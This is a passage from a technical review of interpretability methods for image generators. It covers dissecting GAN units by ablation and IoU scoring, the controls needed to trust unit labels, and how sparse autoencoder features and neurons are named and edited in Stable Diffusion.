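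The totals rise, but batch statistics reduced the number of object units from 74 to 55 and made the best bed unit worse, and the whole gain came from parts. With only one trained model per version, we can't tell how much the counts would vary between training runs. Still, the comparison shows that fairly small changes in training or architecture can come with quite different counts, even within one family of generators. The researchers also followed a single training run of another bedroom generator and found that the number of object units and their average IoU both increased during training.

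### Switching units off and on

A unit's map can match trees without the unit having any part in drawing them. Bau and colleagues tested this by changing the activations of a set of units U at locations P and letting the remaining layers finish the picture:

- Ablation sets the units to zero, which gives an image x_a.
- Insertion sets them to k, which gives an image x_i. For each unit, k is its average activation at locations where the object is present.

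The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds in the two images:

δ_{U→c} = E_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] − E_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]

The researchers divided s_c by its average in unedited images so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared. If trees cover 10% of the pixels in unedited images, 14% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is (14 − 4) / 10 = 1.

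The formula works for a single unit, but objects tended to depend on more than one, so the researchers looked for sets. A layer of 512 units has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to try. They instead gave each unit a weight α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention changes it, and then adjusted all the weights together by gradient descent to minimise

−δ_{α→c} + λ‖α‖₂

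The λ term penalises large weights and so favours a small set of units. The search started from the units' IoU scores, and the researchers kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can hardly omit objects that appear in nearly every training picture, such as chairs in a conference room. Alternatively, such objects may depend on more than 20 units. The living-room generator had 65 units for sofas in one layer, so ablating 20 could leave most of them intact.

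In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees in a church generator, across 10,000 images. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The units therefore help to draw trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained without them.

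The same study shows why one unit is rarely enough to account for an object. It used the peak activation of a single window unit in a kitchen generator to predict whether an image contained a large window. The prediction was right for 78.2% of images in a sample where half had a large window. But some images contained large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units must also be able to produce them.

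The effect of inserting units depends heavily on the surroundings. When Bau and colleagues inserted the same 20 door units at different places in pictures of churches, doors appeared on buildings, with a size, style and orientation that suited the wall. Insertion worked particularly well where there was already a window. No doors appeared in the sky or on trees. The change to layer 4 was identical everywhere, but it had a smaller effect on later layers near trees and sky than on buildings. "Door unit" is therefore only shorthand for a unit's role, since its effect also depends on the other activations around it.

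Switching off 20 units might also damage the picture in general, which could make objects harder to recognise. Another experiment makes this less likely. The researchers found 20 units, in a layer of 512, that were most active in images with visible flaws. Switching these off improved the FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Removing a few units therefore doesn't by itself spoil the pictures, although the researchers did not count trees or windows in this test.

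### How far to trust the names

An IoU threshold of 0.05 is very low. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and a unit's mask covers a random 10%, they overlap by chance on about 1% of the pixels and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053. The mask also agrees with the concept's segmentation on about 82% of the pixels, so the unit passes both tests without tracking the concept. A unit can also match a concept by responding only to location. Ceilings are nearly always at the top of the picture, so a unit that is active along the top of every image would match them fairly well.

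Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes similar objections to Network Dissection. He points out that its cutoff of 0.04 is unexplained, and that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units matched airplanes. Above all, he argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing the unit also takes away what the concept does in the network. He considers *GAN Dissection* a strong step in the right direction because it tests this.

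A selective unit can still have a low score. In these generators, layer 4 has an 8 × 8 grid for a 256 × 256 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Even a unit that responds only to lamps would have a blurred outline and a modest IoU. For classifiers, Network Dissection limits scores further because it counts each unit as on only at the 0.5% of locations where it is most active, instead of fitting the cutoff to each concept. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels then can't score much above 0.1, however selective the unit is. The 2020 study uses a similar rule, with the top 1%, for both classifiers and GANs, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in *GAN Dissection*.

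The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report in the 2020 study that its mIoU for objects is 23.4%, averaged over hundreds of classes. It is even less reliable on poor images. In an older GAN trained on bedrooms, distorted images led to units being given names such as "sky", "ground" and "building". Leaving out the units whose most strongly activating images looked least realistic removed many of these false names. Any comparison between generators of different quality has to allow for the network's lower reliability on poor images.

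The best check is to ask people. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues showed between five and nine raters the images in which the unit was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for one or two words. The results were:

- For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word.
- Of these, 154 also had an automatic name with an IoU above 0.05.
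- For 104 of the 154, the automatic name was the same word.

Most of the other 50 names were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa". When asked to judge the automatic names directly, most raters accepted 149 of the 154. In the remaining five cases, the raters had seen only a unit's 20 strongest images, while the program used 1,000. One unit looked like a sofa unit in the top images but was mostly active on ceilings in the larger sample, so relying on top images can hide a unit's other responses.

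People also agreed on names for 47 units that the program couldn't confidently name. One of them was active on white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, and the segmentation network has no class for these bars.

The automatic names are thus usually sensible for units that people can name, but people could not agree on a word for 311 of the 512 units. The thesis counts 245 matched units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. If this is the same model, as seems likely, at least 91 of those units had an automatic name but no word that half of the answers shared. Those names may still be right, but this test did not confirm them, so probably fewer units have a clear meaning than were matched.

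Names are also more reliable for some kinds of concept than for others. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate automatic names for units in AlexNet, an image classifier. In its last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the names for object units but only 39% of those for texture units.

### Rotating the channels

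A high count of matched units may also be weak evidence that individual channels are special. A layer's activations at one location form a vector, and each channel is one axis of that space. Concepts may lie along so many directions that almost any axis would match one, in which case finding 200 matched channels would be unsurprising. Earlier research had reported that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units.

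In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the activation vector at each location by a random rotation matrix, which made each new channel a mixture of all the old ones, and repeated the dissection. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the classifications unchanged, and a linear probe refitted to the rotated activations is as accurate as before.

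The number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. In the example in Bau's thesis, it fell from 72 to 18. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. The original channels therefore match far more concepts than typical directions in the same space do. The 18 remaining concepts give an idea of how many matches the procedure finds when there is no reason for the axes to line up with anything.

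Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of matches dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of the scene network on activations from a frozen earlier part. Accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% without rotation, so good performance doesn't require channels that match concepts.

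Training can also affect the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images, greatly reduced the number of matches in AlexNet but slightly improved the network's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they did not test this directly.

The rotation control matters for any claim that single units carry concepts, because a high count could otherwise come from a lenient cutoff, a long list of concepts or units that favour one part of the picture. A rotated copy of the layer contains the same information and is scored with the same cutoff and concept list, so only the choice of axes differs. The control also makes comparisons between networks fairer, because it shows how far each network exceeds its own baseline.

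*GAN Dissection* has no such control, although it would be easy to add one by rotating the 512 activations at each location and naming the new channels. Its ablation tests are strong evidence that units affect the picture, since they show that certain sets of channels help to draw trees, but they don't show that channels are better suited to this than other directions. Xu and Zheng found many objects and parts in GAN features using linear extractors that combine thousands of channels, so useful directions need not coincide with single channels. The evidence that the channel axes are special comes mainly from classifiers.

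## Applying the procedure to the channels of a diffusion U-Net

A channel of Stable Diffusion can have 100 maps for a single picture, because generation often takes 50 denoising steps and the sampler usually runs the network twice at each step. Dissecting a diffusion U-Net therefore requires choices that don't arise with a GAN, and these can change how many channels seem to match a concept.

### Which tensor to dissect

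The hidden neurons of the MLPs have the best theoretical case. In Stable Diffusion, each of them computes

h_j = a_j · GELU(b_j)

where a_j and b_j are two weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and GELU is an activation function that pushes negative values towards zero. This operation treats each neuron separately, which gives concepts some reason to line up with single neurons.

The case for labelling individual channels is weakest for attention outputs. As with queries and keys, we can mix the channels within a head in any way without changing the generated image, as long as the next matrix undoes the mixing.

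The outputs of the residual blocks, which contain the convolutions, are an intermediate case. A block adds its result to its input without a final activation function, but the next residual block applies one to each channel. These outputs are the natural choice for a comparison with GANs because they are the closest counterpart to the GAN layers that Bau and colleagues dissected.

The depth of the layer also matters. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a small U-Net to denoise ImageNet photographs without labels or prompts. They averaged each channel's map over the picture and measured how many channels were active at once. Activity was spread over more channels in the encoder blocks than in the middle block and the decoder. The later blocks therefore look like better places to search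 for selective channels, although the last few decoder layers may be less suitable because noise returns there. One layer per resolution level may not be enough, since Meng and colleagues found that the granularity of the activations changes even between layers with the same grid.

### Noise levels

Low noise is usually better for segmentation, but zero noise is a special case because a denoiser should leave a clean image unchanged. In the U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied, the channel averages fell towards zero as the noise disappeared. For Stable Diffusion, *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* (2025) uses timestep 50, and *Revelio* (2024) uses timestep 25.

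A census should also cover some higher noise levels, because a channel might track beds only while the layout is forming. In the middle block of the ImageNet U-Net, more noise mostly made the activations larger and barely changed the pattern across channels. A cutoff that suits timestep 50 could therefore mark far too many pixels as active at timestep 250, so each noise level needs its own cutoff.

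### Photographs or generated pictures

People have already labelled many of the photographs used for noising, so the scores don't depend on a segmentation network. Noised photographs also need only one run of the U-Net per noise level. Using generated pictures is closer to the GAN experiments, and it lets the researcher switch off a channel and see how the final image changes.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of neurons in different networks that respond to the same places in the same images. They had to use generated images because they studied one-step diffusion models, which turn pure noise into a picture in a single run. To see how much the choice of images matters, they matched two recognition models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, on photographs and then on generated pictures. The generated pictures produced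 about 93% as many pairs, and roughly 80% of all the pairs found appeared in both sets. However, this test did not include a denoiser.

With generated pictures, the researcher must also decide which image to segment. The finished picture is sharp enough for a segmentation network to label reliably. But at an early step the bed may not yet be in its final position, so even a perfect bed channel would score badly against the finished bed. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this effect for sparse features, whose maps match the finished scene better as denoising proceeds.

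The alternative is to segment the model's current estimate of the clean image, x̂_0. This tests whether a channel matches the bed as it appears in that estimate, but early estimates are blurry, so the segmentation network may miss the bed. Scoring against both masks makes sense because a channel that matches only the finished mask may encode the layout before it is visible, while one that matches only the current mask may follow an object that later moves.

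### With or without the prompt

The network usually runs twice per step because of classifier-free guidance, a method for making pictures follow their prompts more closely. One run receives the prompt p and the other an empty prompt ∅. The sampler then combines the two noise estimates:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + w(ε_p − ε_∅)

A weight w above 1 exaggerates the prompt's influence. Each channel has one map from each run.

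In the run with the prompt, a channel can activate on the bed partly because cross-attention has just added information from the word "bed". The run with an empty prompt is better for testing what the network recognises in the image itself, and it is also the obvious choice for photographs, which have no prompt. But it does not remove the prompt's influence from generated pictures, because guidance has already shaped the noisy latent that both runs receive.

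### Cutoffs for negative activations

Network Dissection and *GAN Dissection* count a unit as active wherever its activation is above a cutoff. This works well when inactive units are at zero and active ones are positive, as in the ImageNet U-Net, whose activation function outputs no negative numbers. In Stable Diffusion, residual outputs can be positive or negative, and so can the activations of hidden MLP neurons, because a_j can be negative.

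A channel that is at −3 on sofas and near 0 elsewhere would outline sofas perfectly, but selecting only values above a threshold t would never pick them out. The procedure should therefore try both "above t" and "below t" and keep the better result. This gives every channel a second chance to match something by accident, so any baseline must use the same rule.

### How coarse maps cap the score

A coarse grid puts a hard limit on a channel's IoU. On a 16 × 16 map of a 512-pixel image, one cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Suppose a lamp of 20 × 20 pixels lies inside one cell. Without interpolation, the best possible mask is that whole cell, so the IoU cannot exceed

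400 / 1024 ≈ 0.39

The cap depends strongly on the grid. For the same lamp, in the most favourable position on each grid of Stable Diffusion, it is:

| Grid | Pixels per cell | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 × 8 | 0.73 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 × 16 | 0.64 |
| 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 0.39 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 × 64 | 0.10 |

If the lamp instead sits on the corner where four cells of the 16 × 16 grid meet, the best mask covers all four cells, and the cap drops from 0.39 to 0.10. Position also matters for larger objects. A square of 128 × 128 pixels can reach an IoU of 1 when it lines up with the grid, but only 0.68 when it is half a cell off in both directions.

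Smooth interpolation raises the cap on IoU. It turns a single active cell into a rounded peak, so a high cutoff leaves a spot smaller than the cell. If the lamp is in the middle of its cell, bilinear interpolation can raise the IoU to about 0.75. The IoU is lower for an off-centre lamp unless the values of neighbouring cells shift the peak towards it.

The fairest solution is probably to report the cap along with the score. To estimate the cap, a researcher can shrink the true masks to the channel's grid, enlarge them again in the same way as the channel's map, and measure their IoU with the originals at the best cutoff. A channel with an IoU of 0.3 is a very good detector if the cap is 0.35, but not if it is 0.9. Reporting the cap matters when comparing model families, because the GAN layers with the most object units had only 8 × 8 cells for the whole image.

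### Controls that make a label credible

Each channel's label comes from the best of 2,340 scores, one for each combination of the 390 objects, parts and materials from *GAN Dissection*, three noise levels and two directions for the cutoff. The best score may be high partly by chance, so the researcher should choose the concept, noise level, direction and cutoff on one set of images and measure the IoU on another.

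Testing on held-out images doesn't rule out matches that arise from location alone, because those matches recur on new images. Suppose beds fill the lower half of 60% of the pictures and are absent from the rest. A mask that always covers the lower half then has an IoU of 0.6, whatever the pictures show. This is a realistic worry because *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* reports positional embeddings in these features. *Revelio* also found that sparse features at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 responded to foreground objects in similar positions.

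One control is to score a fixed mask that shows where the concept usually appears. Another is to pair each channel's maps with the bed masks of other pictures. A channel that really responds to beds should score clearly higher with the masks from the same pictures than with those from other pictures.

Applying the procedure to an untrained copy of the U-Net shows how many labels come from the architecture alone. Random filters still respond to brightness and edges, so some untrained channels may well match skies or lamps. Dravid and colleagues used similar controls in their search for matching neurons. They found very few pairs with untrained networks, and only about 20 to 100 pairs after shuffling one trained model's activations across images and positions.

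The last control is the rotated copy of the layer, which tests whether the channel axes are more interpretable than other axes. It is essential for attention outputs. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also used dissection to study how interpretable a network's axes are.

### What researchers have found about single channels

Kadkhodaie and colleagues come closest to a census. They measured the selectivity of all 512 channels in the middle block of their U-Net on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Let c_k be a channel's average activation in picture k, out of n pictures. Their measure is the participation ratio,

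PR = (Σ c_k)² / (n Σ c_k²)

If a channel is equally active in m of n pictures and inactive in the rest, the ratio is m/n, so a selective channel has a low ratio.

The channels fell roughly into two groups. Some were selective, responding to only a small fraction of the pictures, while others responded to most of them. The pictures that most strongly activated four of the selective channels showed regular lattices, birds on branches, cylindrical objects that filled the frame, and dog faces. The channels that responded to most pictures were harder to interpret, and the researchers suggest that they capture properties such as brightness and the overall structure of a scene.

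A rarely active channel may still be polysemantic. One that responds to dog faces in 1% of images and to lattices in another 1% would have a ratio of about 0.02 and count as highly selective. The measure also leaves out where in the image a channel is active. Location would be hard to interpret in this U-Net, because every value in the middle block can depend on an area of 84 × 84 pixels, which is larger than the 64 × 64 images.

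Object names may also not be the best labels for this network's channels. When the researchers clustered pictures by their channel averages, the clusters grouped dogs of different breeds in the same pose, and cars facing the same way. A census limited to object names would miss channels for pose or symmetry, just as GAN dissection missed the unit for white bars.

The evidence on hidden MLP neurons comes from diffusion transformers, not U-Nets. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, to judge whether each neuron responded to a single visual feature, based on the 20 images that most activated it and the neuron's maps. They compared neurons that had a match in another network with neurons that did not. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged that more of the matched neurons and fewer of the unmatched ones responded to a single feature. Their main results are for OpenCLIP, and they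 report the same trend for diffusion models.

The matched neurons are a minority, and their share shrinks as models get larger. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones. The judge saw only the top 20 images, so it could easily have missed a neuron's other responses.

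### Cones: weights whose removal makes a subject appear

Two well-known papers claim to find neurons for particular concepts in Stable Diffusion, but neither uses "neuron" to mean a channel. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) use it to mean a single weight in the attention layers' key and value matrices. They want the model to draw a specific subject, such as one particular cat, given three to five photographs of it.

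Let L be a loss that is low when the model can reproduce this cat while still drawing other cats normally. Shrinking a weight θ to αθ, with α slightly below 1, changes the loss by about

−(1 − α) · θ · ∂L/∂θ

If θ · ∂L/∂θ is positive, shrinking the weight makes the model better at drawing the cat. The program adds up this quantity over several small steps and selects the weights whose total exceeds a threshold. For a single subject, it selected about 1.3% of the weights in these layers.

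Setting the selected weights to zero made the cat appear in new pictures, and its outline appeared in the attention map of the made-up word that stands for it. Ablation in a GAN has the opposite effect, since switching off tree units removes trees. Liu and colleagues' method is better described as a way to customise the model by deleting weights instead of adjusting them. The deleted weights can't be where the model stores the cat, because the cat appears without them.

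The weights selected for different subjects overlapped little. In one layer, the sets for a cat and a wooden pot shared only 2.4% of their weights. Zeroing both sets made the model draw both subjects. This is useful for editing, but it doesn't show that any channel outlines cats.

### ConceptPrune: weights whose removal erases a concept

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, worked in the more familiar direction and removed concepts. Their "neuron" is also a single weight, this time in the second matrix of each MLP, which converts the hidden neurons into the layer's output. They compared target prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", with reference prompts, such as "a cat". The score of the weight from hidden neuron j to output i is

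S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖h_j‖

where ‖h_j‖ measures the overall size of the hidden neuron's activations across all prompts and image locations. They selected a weight if it was among the top 2% for its output on the target prompts and also scored higher there than on the reference prompts. They then removed every weight selected in any of the first 10 of 50 denoising steps.

The weight is the same size for both sets of prompts, so the second condition depends only on whether hidden neuron j is more active for the target. In this respect the method tests units. But it adds up activity over the whole image, so it can't distinguish a neuron that outlines parachutes from one that is active everywhere when the prompt mentions a parachute.

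Pruning worked well. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in only 1.7% of the pictures meant to show it, while accuracy on the other objects was 85.9%. In a test on four objects, the result depended heavily on which layer was pruned. The classifier still recognised the erased object in 2% of pictures on average when the second MLP matrix was pruned, compared with 33% for the first matrix and 29% for the value matrices in cross-attention. This fits the theoretical case for hidden neurons, which are the inputs to the second matrix, but it is only indirect evidence.

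The erasure was incomplete and somewhat imprecise. Adversarial prompts designed to bring the erased object back succeeded in 34% of attempts for parachutes and about 22% for churches. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds, probably because some of the weights were involved in drawing spaniels or dogs in general.

That side effect illustrates how selecting weights by their effect on a chosen subject differs from a census. The search looks for weights that matter for the springer. It does not test what else those weights do, and it ignores the weights it did not select. Because the method always considers the top 2% of weights for each output, it can find candidates for almost any concept, including one that the network spreads over thousands of neurons. A census looks for the best-fitting concept for every unit in a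 layer and also counts the units that fit none.

### Whether a census exists

No published study seems to have applied the procedure, with segmentation masks, to every channel of a layer in a diffusion U-Net. In *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 studies from a search in March 2025. Their table lists 20 on the network's internal features, including *Cones* and the segmenter of Baranchuk and colleagues, but describes none as a mask-based survey of single channels. The later work on ImageNet channels and on matched neurons covers whole populations of units but doesn't use masks. RIEBench, an image-editing benchmark, compares neurons with sparse features by the effects of editing them.

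The missing census would take little compute. Passing 1,000 labelled photographs through Stable Diffusion at three noise levels takes 3,000 runs of the U-Net, as many as generating 30 pictures with guidance. The rotated copies can reuse the saved activations.

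## Naming learned sparse features instead of raw channels

There is still no census of raw channels, but several groups have given names to directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a diffusion model's activations. Each direction is a weighted combination of channels that the SAE learns without labels. Each also has its own map over the image, which researchers can compare with segmentation masks as they would a channel's map.

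### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Berk Tinaz, Zalan Fabian and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did not use a layer's full activations but the update that a transformer block makes. The block adds its result to its input, so the update at location (i, j) is

x = output[i, j] − input[i, j]

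This vector has 1,280 entries, one per channel. The SAE's encoder converts it into a vector z with 5,120 entries, and the decoder converts z back into an approximation of x:

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc (x − b) ) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Here k is 10 or 20, so at most k of the 5,120 sparse features are nonzero at each location. The direction of feature i is f_i, the i-th column of W_dec, and z_i is the feature's strength at a given location. The weights are the same everywhere on the grid, so the values of z_i across all locations form the feature's map.

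Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Some features tend to stop activating during training, so the loss includes an extra term, weighted by 1/32, that trains the features that have been inactive longest to reconstruct the remaining error.

An SAE can separate the bed, window and lamp from the earlier example. The three channels had the values (1, 0, 1) on the bed, (1, 1, 0) on the window and (0, 1, 1) on the lamp, and no channel alone reached an IoU above 1/2 for any object. Suppose an SAE with k = 1 and b = 0 uses these three vectors as the rows of W_enc. At a bed location the three scores are 2, 1 and 1, so TopK keeps only the 2. If the decoder's column for that feature is (½, 0, ½), the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0, 1). The feature is active on the whole bed and nowhere else, so its IoU is 1, even though each channel still responds to two objects.

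Tinaz and colleagues took activations from 200,000 prompts at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation. They trained 36 separate SAEs, one for each combination of these three moments, three blocks near the bottleneck, runs with or without the prompt, and two values of k. Feature numbers don't correspond from one SAE to another.

### Labelling features with masks

The labelling procedure resembles GAN dissection, with newer segmentation tools:

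1. Generate images from 40,000 prompts that the SAE did not see in training, and save every feature's map.
2. Run RAM, an image tagger, to list the objects in each finished image.
3. Use Grounding DINO, an object detector, to locate the listed objects.
4. Use Segment Anything to outline each detected object, which gives a mask with a name.
5. Rescale each feature's map to run from 0 to 1 and switch on every location above 0.1.
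6. If the IoU of this map and an object's mask exceeds 0.5, add the object's name to the feature's list.

A feature can therefore have several labels. One feature's labels include "field", "pasture", "lawn", "golf course" and "football field", while another's only label is "tree". The researchers summarise a feature's labels by averaging their Word2Vec embeddings, which are vectors that are close together for words with similar uses.

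The threshold of 0.5 is ten times the 0.05 used in *GAN Dissection*, but the labels are not necessarily ten times as reliable. Bau and colleagues computed one IoU over 1,000 images, so activity in images without the concept lowered a unit's score. Tinaz and colleagues seem to compare maps and masks image by image. If so, one good match is enough for a label, and activity in other images doesn't lower the score. A feature active across the whole picture has an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture, so it would be labelled with anything that fills more than half the frame in even one image, such as a wall, a lawn or a face.

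The threshold also penalizes small objects. The bottleneck grid is so coarse that an object smaller than about 45 × 45 pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.5 unless smoothing shrinks the active spot. As a result, a good lamp feature could go unnamed while a vague background feature gets several names.

The researchers also looked at the maps and found that most of the strongest features covered a region with one meaning, such as a face, a hat or a plate of food. Several features often covered the same region. Others were active almost evenly across the picture and may encode its style. Some responded only to a corner or an edge of the picture, whatever it showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these last features are a by-product of TopK, which allows k features at every location, even where fewer than k are meaningful.

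### Predicting and changing the layout

The researchers then used the labels to test how early the features reveal where objects will appear. At each location, they took the most active features, averaged the word vectors of their labels, and compared the result with the word vector of a noun in the prompt. Locations with high similarity formed the predicted mask.

On 5,000 new prompts, features from the bottleneck at the first step predicted the final masks with an IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable at that point. The scores were higher at the middle step and had mostly levelled off by then. Chen and colleagues also found the layout early, using linear probes.

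An IoU of 0.26 is low on its own. Marking the whole picture as the object would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it, and Tinaz and colleagues report no such baseline. But the score may understate the features' accuracy, since they found that the masks predicted at the end of generation were often more accurate than the automatic masks used as ground truth.

Features from the run with an empty prompt also predicted the layout, though less accurately. At the first step, this run's input is random noise that no guided step has changed yet, so any successful prediction at that step must come from the pattern of the noise or from where such objects usually appear, not from the prompt.

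Stronger evidence comes from interventions. The researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by editing the bottleneck's update. If C is the set of features labelled with the object, the edit is

inside the chosen quarter: x + β‖z‖ · Σ_{c∈C} f_c

outside it: x − Σ_{c∈C} f_c

Here β sets the strength of the edit. The test used ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a door, and all four quarters of the image. CLIPSeg, a model that finds objects from their names, then located the object's centre. The centre was in the correct quarter 80% of the time for early edits, 35% for edits in the middle of generation and 23% for late ones, compared with 25% by chance.

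The comparison is not quite even, because β was 4,000 for early edits, 400 for middle ones and 1,000 for late ones. However, the middle edits already distorted the pictures, so a higher β might not have helped. In one middle edit, the "book" features turned a teacup in the chosen corner into a book instead of moving the large book already in the picture. Chen and colleagues, using a different method, had also found that late edits could not move objects effectively.

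Style features, by contrast, worked best in the middle of generation. The researchers added a feature for a cartoon look, painting or beach scenes at every location in the image and checked whether the image became more similar to the feature's labels. It did in 93% of cases in the middle, 69% at the start and 78% at the end. Any increase counted as a success, however small, so the average increase is more informative. It was three times as large in the middle as at the start or end.

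### Sparse features against neurons

These experiments show that sparse features can match objects and affect the picture, but don't test whether the features are better than the network's own units. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *One-Step is Enough*, using SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. They used 1.5 million prompts to train SAEs with 5,120 features for each of the four transformer blocks that affected the image most. Two of the blocks are in the decoder, one is at the bottleneck and one is in the encoder.

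As a measure of specificity, they took ten random images from the 5% that most activated each feature and computed the images' average similarity using CLIP embeddings. They did the same for the hidden MLP neurons inside each block:

| Transformer block | Sparse features | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Decoder, first | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Decoder, second | 0.73 | 0.66 |

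Random images scored 0.57 and images generated from the same prompt scored 0.89. Sparse features are more specific than neurons on average, clearly in the encoder block but only slightly at the bottleneck. But the scores vary a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen neuron is more specific than a randomly chosen sparse feature about 20% of the time in the encoder block and 40% of the time at the bottleneck.

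This measure ignores location, so a feature that is active on the sky in pictures of dogs could score as well as one that outlines the dogs. It is also weak evidence that a feature responds to every example of its concept. For the encoder block, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, describe each feature, and then generated images from prompts close to the description. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. A feature named "eyewear" might therefore miss many pairs of glasses, although some of the misses could be due to wrong descriptions or images that did not follow their prompts.

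### The RIEBench editing test

RIEBench, the editing benchmark from the same study, compares sparse features and neurons by what they do to an image. In one example, the model generates a "cute little bunny with big eyes" and a "cute little pig with big eyes" from the same noise. The goal is to make the bunny more like the pig by transferring parts of the pig's activations. The procedure is:

1. Outline the pig and the bunny with a segmentation model.
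2. Average each feature's activation inside the two masks, which gives s_pig and s_bunny.
3. Rank the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on the pig:

   γ = s_pig / Σ s_pig − s_bunny / Σ s_bunny

4. Generate the bunny again, adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

CLIP similarity then measures how well the picture fits the pig prompt, and LPIPS measures how visibly it differs from the original bunny picture. A good set of features gives high similarity to the new prompt and low LPIPS. The test has 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories of edit.

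One baseline was the 51,200 hidden MLP neurons in each block, 5,120 from each of its ten layers. The other was a form of activation steering that subtracts the bunny's whole update inside its mask and adds the pig's, without splitting either update into features.

Sparse features did better than both in eight categories: changing an object, adding one, and changing the content, pose, colour, material, background or style. At the same distance from the original picture, they brought the result closer to the new prompt. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was the object reappearing elsewhere.

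Surkov and colleagues present this advantage as curves for each category rather than as a single number. Their comments suggest that it is moderate, since they note that neurons also cover a good range of edits and that plain steering is highly effective. Transferring more sparse features brings the result closer to that of steering, apart from the reconstruction error. The main benefit of the features is therefore finer control over how much to transfer.

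The neuron baseline is also limited because the two methods intervene in different places. A neuron in an early layer of the block affects all the layers after it, while a sparse feature enters only at the block's output. The benchmark shows that a learned dictionary is a better editing tool than hidden neurons, but it doesn't test the 1,280 channels of the output itself, which are closer to the GAN units of Bau and colleagues.

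The second decoder block supplied most of the features used to edit colour, material, background and style, and the first decoder block supplied most of those used for other edits. Editing a feature in either block changed the area where it was active much more than the rest of the picture, so the feature's map is a fair guide to where it acts. Some features in the first decoder block appeared to follow parts of objects, such as collars, the buttons on a suit or an animal's lower jaw, but the researchers did not score them against part masks.

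The features also worked in SDXL's ordinary multi-step generation without retraining. With classifier-free guidance, adding a feature to both the run with the prompt and the run without it had little effect, probably because shifting both noise estimates by δ shifts the combined estimate by only δ. Shifting only the estimate with the prompt moves the combined estimate by wδ, where w is the guidance weight, which is several times as much at the usual weights.

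### Label purity without masks

*Revelio* instead used SAEs to find out how specific the information in each layer is. The researchers passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and pooled each channel's map into a single number before training an SAE with k = 32. Each feature therefore has only one value per photograph. It may respond to photographs of Samoyeds, but it can't show where the dog is, so this method yields no masks.

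To measure purity, they took the 1,000 most active features and found the ten photographs that activated each one most. For each feature, they computed the standard deviation of its ten photographs' class numbers, and they averaged this over the features. A value of 0 would mean that each feature's ten photographs all show the same class.

On the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog, the second decoder level had the best (lowest) value, 8.59, compared with 9.48 at the bottleneck. On Caltech-101, whose 101 classes range from elephants to sailing ships, the bottleneck had the best value, 9.35, and the value rose to 25.61 at the third decoder level. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck captures coarse shape and the second decoder level captures finer detail.

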